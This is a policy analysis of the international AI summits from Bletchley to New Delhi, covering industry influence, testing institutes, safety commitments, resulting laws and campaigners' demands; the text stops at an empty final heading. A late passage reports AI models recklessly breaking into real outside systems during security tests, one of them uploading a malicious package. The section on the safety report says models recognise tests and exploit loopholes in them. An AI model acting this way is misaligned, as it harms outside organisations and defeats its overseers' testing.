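Before the speech, Kak also responded to the companies' new promise to let governments test their models. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the agreement fragile until lawmakers made it binding. She asked why a developer would change a product in a way that hurt its profits, and whether testers would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent. She wanted enforceable consequences when tests found harm, and wanted no system widely released until its developer had dealt with the risks. She said systems already on the market also needed attention because of their known effects on jobs, privacy and information. She asked "safety for whom?", and argued that people should examine AI where it is used as well as in laboratories.

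Kak's complaint about inevitability is a good example of agenda-setting. If everyone at a meeting assumes that companies will build larger models, they will discuss how to test those models but not whether to build them, so nobody has to lobby against a proposal to stop. But her speech is weak evidence that the companies deliberately controlled the agenda, since many governments and academics at Bletchley probably shared the assumption.

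### Safety pledges based on company policies

Company influence is easiest to trace in the safety pledges made at Seoul. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes them as promises to publish policies on "responsible capability scaling". That phrase resembles the name of Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, and the pledges follow the same basic design.

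Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that "if-then" commitments of this kind, which tie safeguards to test results, can steer regulators towards letting the industry govern itself. A company that already has a respectable-looking policy can present it as the natural starting point for public rules. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its policy would not "alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments. Wei and colleagues added that such influence is not always harmful and that self-regulation can be useful.

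Using the companies' design was practical for the hosts because it already existed, the companies were willing to sign it, and inventing a different system would have taken longer. Four leading developers later loosened their pledges, which suggests the pledges had constrained them somewhat. But adopting the design let each company judge its own models. This is agenda-setting by the industry. It amounts to capture only if the companies' influence kept governments from adopting something better for the public, and nothing published so far shows that a stricter plan was under consideration at Seoul.

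### Investment deals in Paris and New Delhi

President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. In a speech published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he told executives and investors to choose France and Europe for AI, and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He advertised the country's nuclear electricity, 35 sites available for data centres, and a large supply of trained engineers. He also complained that Europe was usually too slow and promised to simplify regulations. He said he had "got the message" from investors that day and would speed up permits for data centres.

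Much of the money came from outside the AI industry. Verdict reported €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and perhaps €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, against a little over €1.2 billion from Amazon. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) reports that Macron and the Emirati president agreed on their countries' deal several days before the summit's main meetings, and that it includes a data centre of up to a gigawatt. The European Commission used the summit to launch its own €200 billion investment plan, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*.

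The figures were even larger in New Delhi, where India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion, with another $20 billion for venture capital and advanced technology. Tech Wire Asia (2026) noted that Indian conglomerates led the investment, with Reliance Industries alone planning to spend $110 billion over seven years. Foreign developers also took part, and Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* mentions a partnership between OpenAI and the Tata Group.

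These deals gave both hosts a reason not to upset investors and gave investors access to heads of government, but an offer of money is not necessarily pressure. Birhane and colleagues include "economic coercion of government" among their mechanisms. After a disagreement over an article about the French developer Mistral, they decided that this category required an explicit threat. Governments and reporters described no such threat in their accounts of the summit announcements. Macron's remark about permits comes closest to showing influence, because he linked a promise to what investors had told him. However, the remark concerned the speed of construction, not the wording of the Paris statement.

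### Lobbying around the summits

The summits have no lobbying register comparable to those in Washington and Brussels, and much less is publicly known about lobbying at them. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members that year were with industry.

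Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, wrote in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in a year, while a leading fund for European civil society work on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. The comparison is uneven because the first figure covers lobbying on every subject and the second covers a single fund, but it still suggests how hard it would be for campaigners to match the companies at a summit.

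Summits also let companies talk to officials who are writing laws. Carolan made this point about the separate Dublin summit, where European commissioners and Irish ministers were due to appear alongside large AI companies during the last stage of talks to "simplify" the EU's digital rules. Her article shows that the companies had an opportunity to lobby, but finding out whether they changed the rules would require evidence from the negotiations.

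### Does a focus on extreme risks help the industry?

Many critics of the Bletchley summit believed that its subject favoured the industry. On the first morning, Damini Satija of Amnesty International said the agenda "clearly favours interests of the tech industry" and urged governments not to be led by "speculative discourses" about existential threats at the expense of people already suffering from AI. She pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraud the week before. An earlier British system had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations, and Amnesty had documented a discriminatory system that the Dutch tax authorities used on child benefit claims. In these cases governments were using the technology against their own citizens, so ignoring such harms suited ministers at least as much as companies.

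Marsh gave several reasons why a company might benefit from warnings that its products could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes attract journalists, and buyers may want a machine that sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity. Organisations that study extreme risks are often well funded and connected to technology companies, so a summit on their subject gives more influence to people who already have it. The foundation Luminate similarly warned that the focus on frontier AI could restrict the discussion to governments and large companies. But Marsh thought that well-meaning technologists might simply find new technology more interesting than more immediate harms. He also accepted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones.

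Yew and Judge describe how safety research can delay regulation. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show whether a model is dangerous, which supports relying on voluntary policies. They also call the science of testing "nascent", which supports waiting before passing laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this second argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of advanced models, writing that the young science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere, and a scientifically sound test can still help a company argue against a law. Amodei may also be right, since a law that requires unreliable tests could do little good.

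One objection is that companies have fought laws about extreme risks. SB 1047 would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on only the largest developers, and only for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a strong critic of the industry, says that large parts of the industry opposed the bill "with all their might". If worry about catastrophe were good for business, companies should have welcomed this kind of law. Most of them also seemed comfortable when the summits moved away from safety, and in Paris they showed new products instead of their plans for managing risk. Amodei, who regretted the change, was an exception among company leaders.

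The two sides can be partly reconciled. Companies may benefit when governments discuss extreme risks without regulating them, because this gives the companies a role in the discussion and requires little of them. Once the same worry leads to a binding law, they have a reason to resist. This narrower version of the criticism fits the evidence from both Bletchley and California. It also means that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms share an interest in enforceable rules.

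The claim that extreme risks crowded out present harms is weaker. If it were right, present harms should have received more attention once extreme risks left the agenda. This happened to some extent in Paris, but in New Delhi both subjects received less attention. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) helps to explain this by dividing the debate over AI risk into three camps: people who fear catastrophe, people who study present harms, and "accelerationists", who think regulation would hold back innovation and national power. When the summits turned away from catastrophe, the accelerationists gained more than the rights groups did. In 2026, when almost nothing about extreme risks was left on the programme, Amnesty International still complained that "industry and government deepen their alliances" at the summits.

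The label "speculative" is also less convincing now than it was in 2023. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

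These incidents are very far from human extinction, and human error made Anthropic's possible. But they affected real organisations and involved some of the most capable models acting in ways their developers did not intend, which is what the Bletchley summit was meant to address. A rights group can still reasonably argue that governments should spend more time on welfare systems that wrongly accuse people, but it would now have trouble arguing that the dangers of frontier AI are only hypothetical.

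### Hosts that want investment, and governments that need advice

A summit can suit the industry even if no company has influenced it. France and India had strong reasons of their own to attract money. Macron said he wanted to reduce the gap with other countries and compared the French investment with recent American announcements. The law firm Pinsent Masons saw the event as his chance to show off France as a technology hub. A government with these aims would probably want a friendly summit and a mild declaration whether or not companies asked for them. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, that would not be capture.

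The choice of host explains the change of themes better than company pressure does. The largest AI companies were much the same in 2023 and 2026, but the agenda changed with each host. Sunak, for example, had a reason independent of the industry for choosing extreme risks. Computer Weekly reported that he told the public not to lose sleep over existential risks, but thought that if they happened, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".

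A host's own wishes and the industry's influence are hard to separate, though. Ministers' belief that strict rules would drive investment away may have come partly from companies that repeated it for years. Companies also do not need to lobby a government that is already eager to please them. Stricter lobbying rules would therefore do little for campaigners if the host itself wants a trade fair.

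The other innocent explanation is that governments need companies' technical knowledge. Developers know how they trained their models and what went wrong in testing, while outsiders often have to guess. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers were still releasing such details. A minister who wants to understand the newest systems has to talk to the people who built them. This dependence explains the testing agreements at Bletchley quite well, since nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

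Governments' need for technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the companies' role at the summits. A government that lacks this knowledge could invite a company's engineers and independent scientists without giving chief executives a private meeting with national leaders. Depending on companies for expertise also makes regulatory capture easier. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources as conditions that make an industry prone to capture. Britain's safety institute was supposed to give the government its own experts, but Yew and Judge note that it often does not publish its test results or disclose whether companies acted on them. The public therefore can't easily check whether the government has become less dependent on the companies.

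### What evidence would settle the question?

Each explanation predicts different things in the official records:

| Explanation | What the records should show | What is public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A host planned something stricter, companies objected, and the plan changed to the public's cost | No documented case at a summit |
| Hosts want investment | Officials chose growth as the aim before companies asked for it | Macron's speech states the aim, but not where it came from |
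| Governments need technical advice | Officials follow companies on technical questions but not on others, and rely on them less as they hire their own experts | Testing agreements fit this; private meetings for chief executives do not |

The Paris summit is a good case for investigating company influence. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had backed a French commission's recommendation for a World AI Organization that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The summit's final statement did not create one. Companies, the United States or other governments may have talked France out of it, or French officials may have decided it was unrealistic. Dated drafts and lists of meetings could show which happened.

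Birhane and colleagues describe how Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, used internal documents to argue that technology companies had weakened safety obligations in the EU's AI Act. Doing the same for the summits would be slower, because several governments hold the documents and their laws on access to information differ.

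## What have the summits produced?

The AI summits have mainly produced a regular scientific report on AI risks, a network of government institutes that test AI models, and company promises that resemble later laws in Europe and the United States. The report and the network would probably not exist without the summits. But Britain was already building a testing body before the Bletchley summit, and the ideas behind the laws are older than the Seoul summit.

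### The best case for the series

The fullest defence is still the January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. It credits the summits with three successes:

1. **They filled a gap.** The OECD, the G7 and the UN deal with AI more broadly, while the summits concentrated on the most capable systems.
2. **They kept going without a formal structure.** Each meeting built on the last, as when governments at Seoul got companies to promise safety frameworks in time for Paris.
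3. **They made governments and companies act.** The involvement of national leaders encouraged companies to give safety a higher priority and strengthened the safety teams inside them.

As evidence, the memo lists the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments, the scientific report and the British and American institutes. Governments did launch all of these at or around a summit. The claim about safety teams has much weaker support, because the memo does not name a team or quote anyone who worked on one. The memo describes itself as a practical guide and "not an academic research paper", and it draws on a workshop with people who had organised earlier summits.

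Several of the 30 authors had a stake in the summits. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the safety institute, and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio chairs the scientific report. Two authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had signed the Seoul commitments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), where the lead authors worked, later held an official closed-door event before the New Delhi summit. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* says the event helped set the summit's agenda.

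The memo may still be right, and organisers know things about a negotiation that outsiders can't easily find out. But people who have spent months arranging a summit want to believe it achieved something, so their claims need checking against other evidence.

The first two claims now look weaker. The New Delhi summit covered almost every use of AI, so the series no longer concentrates on the most capable systems. In a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues wrote that informal structures, host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat were limiting the series' "long-term policy impact". The third claim, that the summits made governments and companies act, matters most and is easier to test.

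### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks. An interim version appeared at Seoul, and the first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

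More than 100 experts contributed to the report. An advisory panel, with members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, commented on a draft. The writers had full control over the content, so no government could veto a finding. The drawback is that governments don't have to accept the findings, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

Some of the findings raise doubts about pre-release testing, on which much of what governments agreed at Bletchley depended. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

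The latest edition covers less than the 2025 report, which discussed bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effect on the environment. It leaves those subjects to others, including a UN scientific panel, and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, though it keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The writers thought careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was greatest. Still, campaigners against present harms have lost part of the only summit product that addressed their concerns in detail. The civil society reviewers include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, but no trade union.

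The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 report but declined to back the final version, although the previous edition had named the Department of Commerce. The government with the most power over the leading AI companies has therefore left the summits' main scientific project. China, the United States' chief rival, is still involved and nominated a member of the panel.

There is little sign that the report changed what governments agreed. In one of its forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, recommended thresholds for dangerous capabilities and called the world's frameworks for managing risk "still immature". The New Delhi Declaration, which his government released later that month, addressed neither point.

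The summits brought scientific advice sooner and focused it on the most capable models. Some international assessment of AI would probably exist without Bletchley, since UN members agreed in September 2024 to create their own scientific panel, but the summits' interim report was already out by then. The report may no longer need the summits. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work for Britain's AI Security Institute and the other five for Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, so its survival probably depends more on British support than on who hosts the next summit.

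### Institutes for testing AI

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government gave £100 million in early 2023, before it announced the summit. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the taskforce's first job was to build Britain's AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models. Rishi Sunak's government redirected it towards safety in June 2023, the month it announced the Bletchley meeting, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. The money and the organisation would have existed without the summit. The summit may have influenced the change of mission, but Sunak's growing interest in extreme risks could equally have led to both.

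The institute soon won some respect from the companies it tested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that this one worked as fast as a start-up. A developer's praise suggests that the institute has the technical skill to run the tests, but it doesn't show that they are strict enough.

At Bletchley, the United States announced its own institute, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required developers of models beyond a certain size to report their training and safety tests to the government. Washington would therefore probably have needed some kind of testing body even without the summit, but the summit gave it a deadline and a British partner.

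The international network has the best-documented link to a summit. In its founding statement, published in San Francisco that November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members were "building on" a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) called the network "arguably the main concrete effort for international coordination". Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A group this size would have been less likely without the Seoul summit, though the British and American institutes might have worked together anyway.

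The network's members compare their methods of testing AI models. This makes it easier for one country to use another's results, and gives developers less reason to complain that each government wants something different. The network cannot stop a company from releasing a model. China and India do not belong to it, and Kenya is the only African member. After Bletchley, Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of technology and development, said she hoped the British institute would consider what safety means in low-income countries (*The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment' or largely symbolic*, Science in Parliament, 2024). The network is poorly placed to do that because most of its members are rich countries.

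### What the institutes' new names mean

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and said that it would not focus on bias. That June, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

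The American centre still tests for some of the dangers that worried governments at Bletchley. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" it would examine. Although Washington had launched the centre at an international safety summit, Lutnick also told it to guard American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. The centre became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses it.

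By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's independence matters more than its name, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). An administration that wants American companies to win could use this arrangement to soften unwelcome test results, although the arrangement doesn't show that anyone has done so.

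The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The UK government said the members had recommitted to the science of testing, and it linked public trust in AI to wider adoption of the technology. The network still does technical work. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, it has since met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice.

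People worried about catastrophe have kept much of what they wanted from these institutes, which have new names but still test whether AI models can help with weapons or hacking. Rights groups have lost more. For example, neither the British nor the American institute now has a clear mission to investigate discrimination.

### China and the United States in one process

Getting both China and the United States to Bletchley was a diplomatic success. Ritchie and colleagues report that some members of Britain's governing party opposed inviting China, and that the organisers weren't sure it would accept. Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China, which ultimately attended and signed.

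But the two governments also talked directly. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was narrower than anything in the Bletchley Declaration but far more definite. The summits' main contribution was to bring both countries together regularly with smaller states.

The United States and China now use the meetings to promote rival plans. In New Delhi, the United States presented a "Tech Corps" to offer technical help abroad and a scheme to connect foreign companies' products with American AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. China's delegation, led by a vice-minister, promoted its country's global AI governance initiative and annual AI conference in Shanghai. The divide between the two countries had widened over that summer's AI meetings, according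 to a Brookings briefing guide (2026). Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but it has not led to a joint project between them.

### From the Seoul promise to three sets of rules

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework. Several rules now require the largest developers to have one:

- **The European Union.** The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. These duties began in August 2025, and the act allows the European Commission to impose fines from August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but obeying the act is not. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.
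- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* explains that large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state.
- **New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

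| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish by February 2025 | Send to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary | Write, follow and publish | Much as in California |
| Risk thresholds | Company sets its own | Company sets its own, but must cover certain risks | Company sets its own for "catastrophic risk", which the law defines | Much as in California |
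| Model too dangerous | "Not to develop or deploy" it | Do not proceed unless the risks are acceptable | No general duty to stop | No general duty to stop |
| Outside testing | Consider the results "as appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | Explain how the company uses outside assessors | Much as in California |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours |
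| Maximum penalty | None | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The laws fix some of the worst weaknesses of the Seoul commitments. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, whereas nobody can enforce the Seoul commitments. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe, for example as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The Seoul companies promised to manage "severe" risks without giving any figure.

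The Seoul commitment to halt dangerous models has fared worse. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. California's law has no such ban. It does require a company to keep any promise in its framework to halt a dangerous model, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against making one. Only the EU code retains something close to the Seoul commitment, and signing the code is voluntary.

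### Influence or resemblance?

Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU code "built upon" commitments from earlier summits. This is plausible because the AI Act tells officials to take "international approaches" into account when they draw up such codes, and the Seoul commitments were an obvious example. Some of the same people worked on both. Bengio led one of the groups that drafted the code, and Charles Martinet, another of the memo's main authors, took part as an independent expert. But this also means that some of the people vouching for the summits' influence worked on the code they say the summits influenced.

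The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, and the act already included special duties for the most powerful models. European officials would have needed a code to explain those duties even without the summit. The summit may have influenced the code's contents and perhaps made companies more willing to sign it.

California's case is similar. SB 1047, SB 53's predecessor, already required developers to write safety protocols when a state senator introduced it in February 2024. Newsom vetoed it that September, but SB 53 kept the idea of a written safety plan. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Some had done so before the Seoul summit. New York then largely copied California.

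Company policies from 2023 could therefore explain most of the resemblance, since the Seoul commitments drew on those policies and lawmakers could also read them directly. The summit's most likely contribution was to make the frameworks look normal. Once companies from several continents had promised to publish them, it became harder for the industry to argue that a law requiring them was unreasonable. This is an inference, and nobody has shown that a particular vote depended on this effect.

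Hosting a summit doesn't necessarily lead to a law at home either. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it didn't commit to an AI bill in its first parliamentary session. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Sceptics can also point to the EU, which *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes as backing away from its strictest proposals around the time of the Paris summit.

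### What the Digital Omnibus changes

These laws could still change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal state laws, but it makes lawsuits against them more likely.

In Europe, the main change is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would postpone the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software used to choose job applicants or decide who receives welfare. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but would instead begin by December 2027 for most such systems and by August 2028 for AI built into certain products. The proposal does not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the law closest to the Seoul commitments.

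This is a fairly good result for people worried about extreme risks, but a bad one for the trade unions and rights groups that objected to Bletchley, because hiring software and automated welfare decisions were among the things they most wanted governments to control. The summits are not much to blame for the delay, since European companies had complained about the cost of the rules and the technical standards were late. But the delay makes it harder to claim that moving from voluntary promises to law has helped both groups equally.

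### The June 2026 export controls

The most forceful action a government has taken against a frontier model had no visible connection to the summits. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials had worried about the hacking abilities of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave its next model, GPT-5.6, only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, then released it publicly on 9 July.

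At Seoul, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. In June, the US government itself held back a model, using a legal power that did not depend on any summit. It had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, a year before Bletchley. But the Commerce Department houses the testing centre that grew out of the American institute, so the summits deserve a little indirect credit if the centre's work informed the decision.

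Supporters of the summits can fairly reply that no summit could have acted this quickly, and that they never meant the meetings to replace national law. But the episode weakens the argument that voluntary promises were the most governments could achieve. At the New Delhi summit four months earlier, the United States had rejected global governance of AI, yet it was willing to use binding powers when it saw a threat to its own security.

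The American approach also has serious faults. Earlier in June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing frontier models and giving the government early access to them (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). According to Lawfare's analysis, this has become a licensing system in practice. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a developer must do to pass, or check whether officials treat every company alike. The final summit declarations, by contrast, were public, although campaigners complained that they had too little influence over them.

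## What do campaigners want changed, and have the hosts agreed?

Campaigners want laws that bind AI companies, a public record of who has kept their summit promises, and a say in what governments discuss and sign. Switzerland, the next host, has agreed to only a small part of this. It has opened its preparatory events to civil society and promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda. Its main announcements up to early December 2026 included no binding rules and left open how anyone would track promises or who would pay for campaigners to travel to Geneva.

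### Compulsory testing and enforceable rules

The demand for binding national rules goes back to a statement that seven organisations and five individuals issued at Bletchley, reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing*. The signatories wanted governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, then to fill the gaps with new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, give people a way to seek redress, make someone legally liable for harm, and let regulators impose sanctions. The signatories denied that this would hold back innovation, pointing to the car, aerospace and life sciences industries.

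Under such laws, an independent tester would check automated welfare systems, such as those Amnesty International criticised, before an agency used them and again once they were deciding real claims. A family that wrongly lost its benefits could seek compensation, and a regulator could penalise whoever was responsible. The signatories also wanted officials to ask whether AI was the right tool for the task, which laboratory tests cannot determine.

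Regulators and researchers, not companies, would set the terms of testers' access to data and models. This would address a weakness of the current voluntary arrangements, in which developers choose their own assessors.

A summit can't pass any of these laws. At most, it could get governments to promise legislation by a certain date, so campaigners who want binding rules may do better lobbying their own parliaments. The European Union, California and New York have since made rules for the largest developers, but these mainly concern severe risks. The 2023 statement expressed at least as much concern about software that sets workers' pay and biometric checks in schools and at borders.

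### A public register of promises

About a week after the New Delhi summit, the Global Network Initiative (an alliance that includes technology companies, academics and rights groups) and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi set out what they wanted from the next host. Both had run events at the summit. One recommendation in their brief, *From Delhi to Geneva*, is that each summit should evaluate progress on past commitments as well as announcing new ones.

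The two organisations explored this further in May 2026, at an online workshop they held with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. More than 65 people from five regions took part. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants asked for a public register in which every promise has a named owner and a deadline, with a review between summits and some form of independent monitoring. They considered several models, including the traffic-light ratings that track countries' responses to UN human rights reviews and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which countries disclose what companies pay them for oil, gas and minerals. The Asian group suggested that proposals for summit sessions should have to include an owner and a review plan for any commitment made there.

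For example, a register would have listed the Seoul ministers' plan on risk thresholds, with the names of the officials responsible for the proposals and the Paris summit as the target date. When that summit opened, anyone could have seen that no proposals had been entered, and reporters could have asked the named officials why.

A register would be much less useful for the New Delhi Declaration, because "taking note" of a charter is not something anyone can check. It could also encourage vagueness, since governments that expect to be listed as failing have a reason to promise less. The workshop's participants seem to have understood this, because they also asked for specific wording. Campaigners could start a register without a host's permission. METR and the Midas Project already track companies' safety frameworks, and a university could do the same for governments.

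### A permanent office

Hickok and colleagues say the lack of a secretariat is one of the summit series' main faults. A permanent secretariat could keep the records and the register and tell everyone how to contribute, which would let campaigners plan and raise money further ahead.

Support for a large institution is weaker than this complaint suggests. The February brief asks only for clarity about how governments choose hosts, coordinate themes and arrange participation. Participants at the May workshop said they did not want a new bureaucracy. The Latin American group complained about "summit proliferation", meaning that overlapping AI meetings had become a problem in themselves.

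Velasco and colleagues compared three versions of such an office. In the lightest, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. In the heaviest, an independent secretariat has its own staff and funding. That version would provide the best continuity and might resist pressure from powerful participants, but governments would have to negotiate its rules and pay for it. Its location could also cause distrust. China, for example, might object to an office at the OECD because it is not a member.

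They preferred a compromise in which a small permanent team works alongside staff each host appoints. That would probably satisfy most campaigners' practical complaints, if the team's job included publishing information for outsiders as well as briefing governments.

### A say over the agenda and the text

The February brief recommends that hosts create formal channels, such as working groups, steering committees or expert advisory groups, for outsiders to help set the agenda and draft the outcome. It also recommends that hosts consult people at existing meetings in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and accept written comments. Hosts would publish a calendar of consultations, the submissions they received and an explanation of how these influenced the final decisions.

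Requiring hosts to explain publicly why they rejected a proposal matters more than the committees, since Paris also had committees and their effect varied. With an explanation, campaigners at least learn whether anyone considered the proposal, and they can challenge the reasons.

The brief's list of documents to publish leaves out the draft declaration. Officials were circulating the Paris and New Delhi texts before those summits opened, so publishing the Geneva draft early would be one of the easiest and most useful changes a host could make. Governments would object that they negotiate more freely in private. They could partly address this objection by releasing one draft a month or two ahead and keeping the later bargaining confidential.

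### Money for travel

At the May workshop, participants from the Global Majority called travel funding and help with visas a prerequisite for taking part. Organisations that study AI's effects in poorer countries can seldom afford a trip to a city like Geneva. The two organisers had brought close to 50 academics and campaigners to New Delhi, but private arrangements like this depend on someone having a grant.

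A host could run a modest travel fund cheaply. If each trip cost 4,000 Swiss francs (an illustrative assumption), bringing 100 people to Geneva would cost 400,000 francs. The organisers would have to choose the recipients openly, though, because a government that pays for its critics to attend can also leave out the ones it dislikes. Remote participation would reach more people. The workshop asked for that too, and for important sessions in languages other than English.

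Hickok and colleagues warn that paying for travel isn't enough. The New Delhi summit supports their warning, since campaigners who had made the trip still could not attend on the leaders' day.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

The Bletchley statement said that companies could not "assign and mark their own homework". Its signatories wanted research that informs AI policy to have "unambiguous independence from industry influence". For a summit, this could mean publishing a list of sponsors, requiring speakers and advisers to declare who funds them, and barring anyone with a financial interest from decisions about testing.

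None of the ten recommendations in the February brief covers sponsorship or conflicts of interest. Transparency in general may have seemed enough, but the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, may also find the subject awkward.

Fair rules on conflicts of interest would affect campaigners and researchers too. Some organisations that study extreme risks have financial or personal ties to AI developers, and independent testers often depend on companies for access to models. Banning everyone with such ties would remove much of the available expertise, so it is probably better to have most participants disclose them and to exclude only those who would be judging their own employer or funder.

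### Limits on the most dangerous AI

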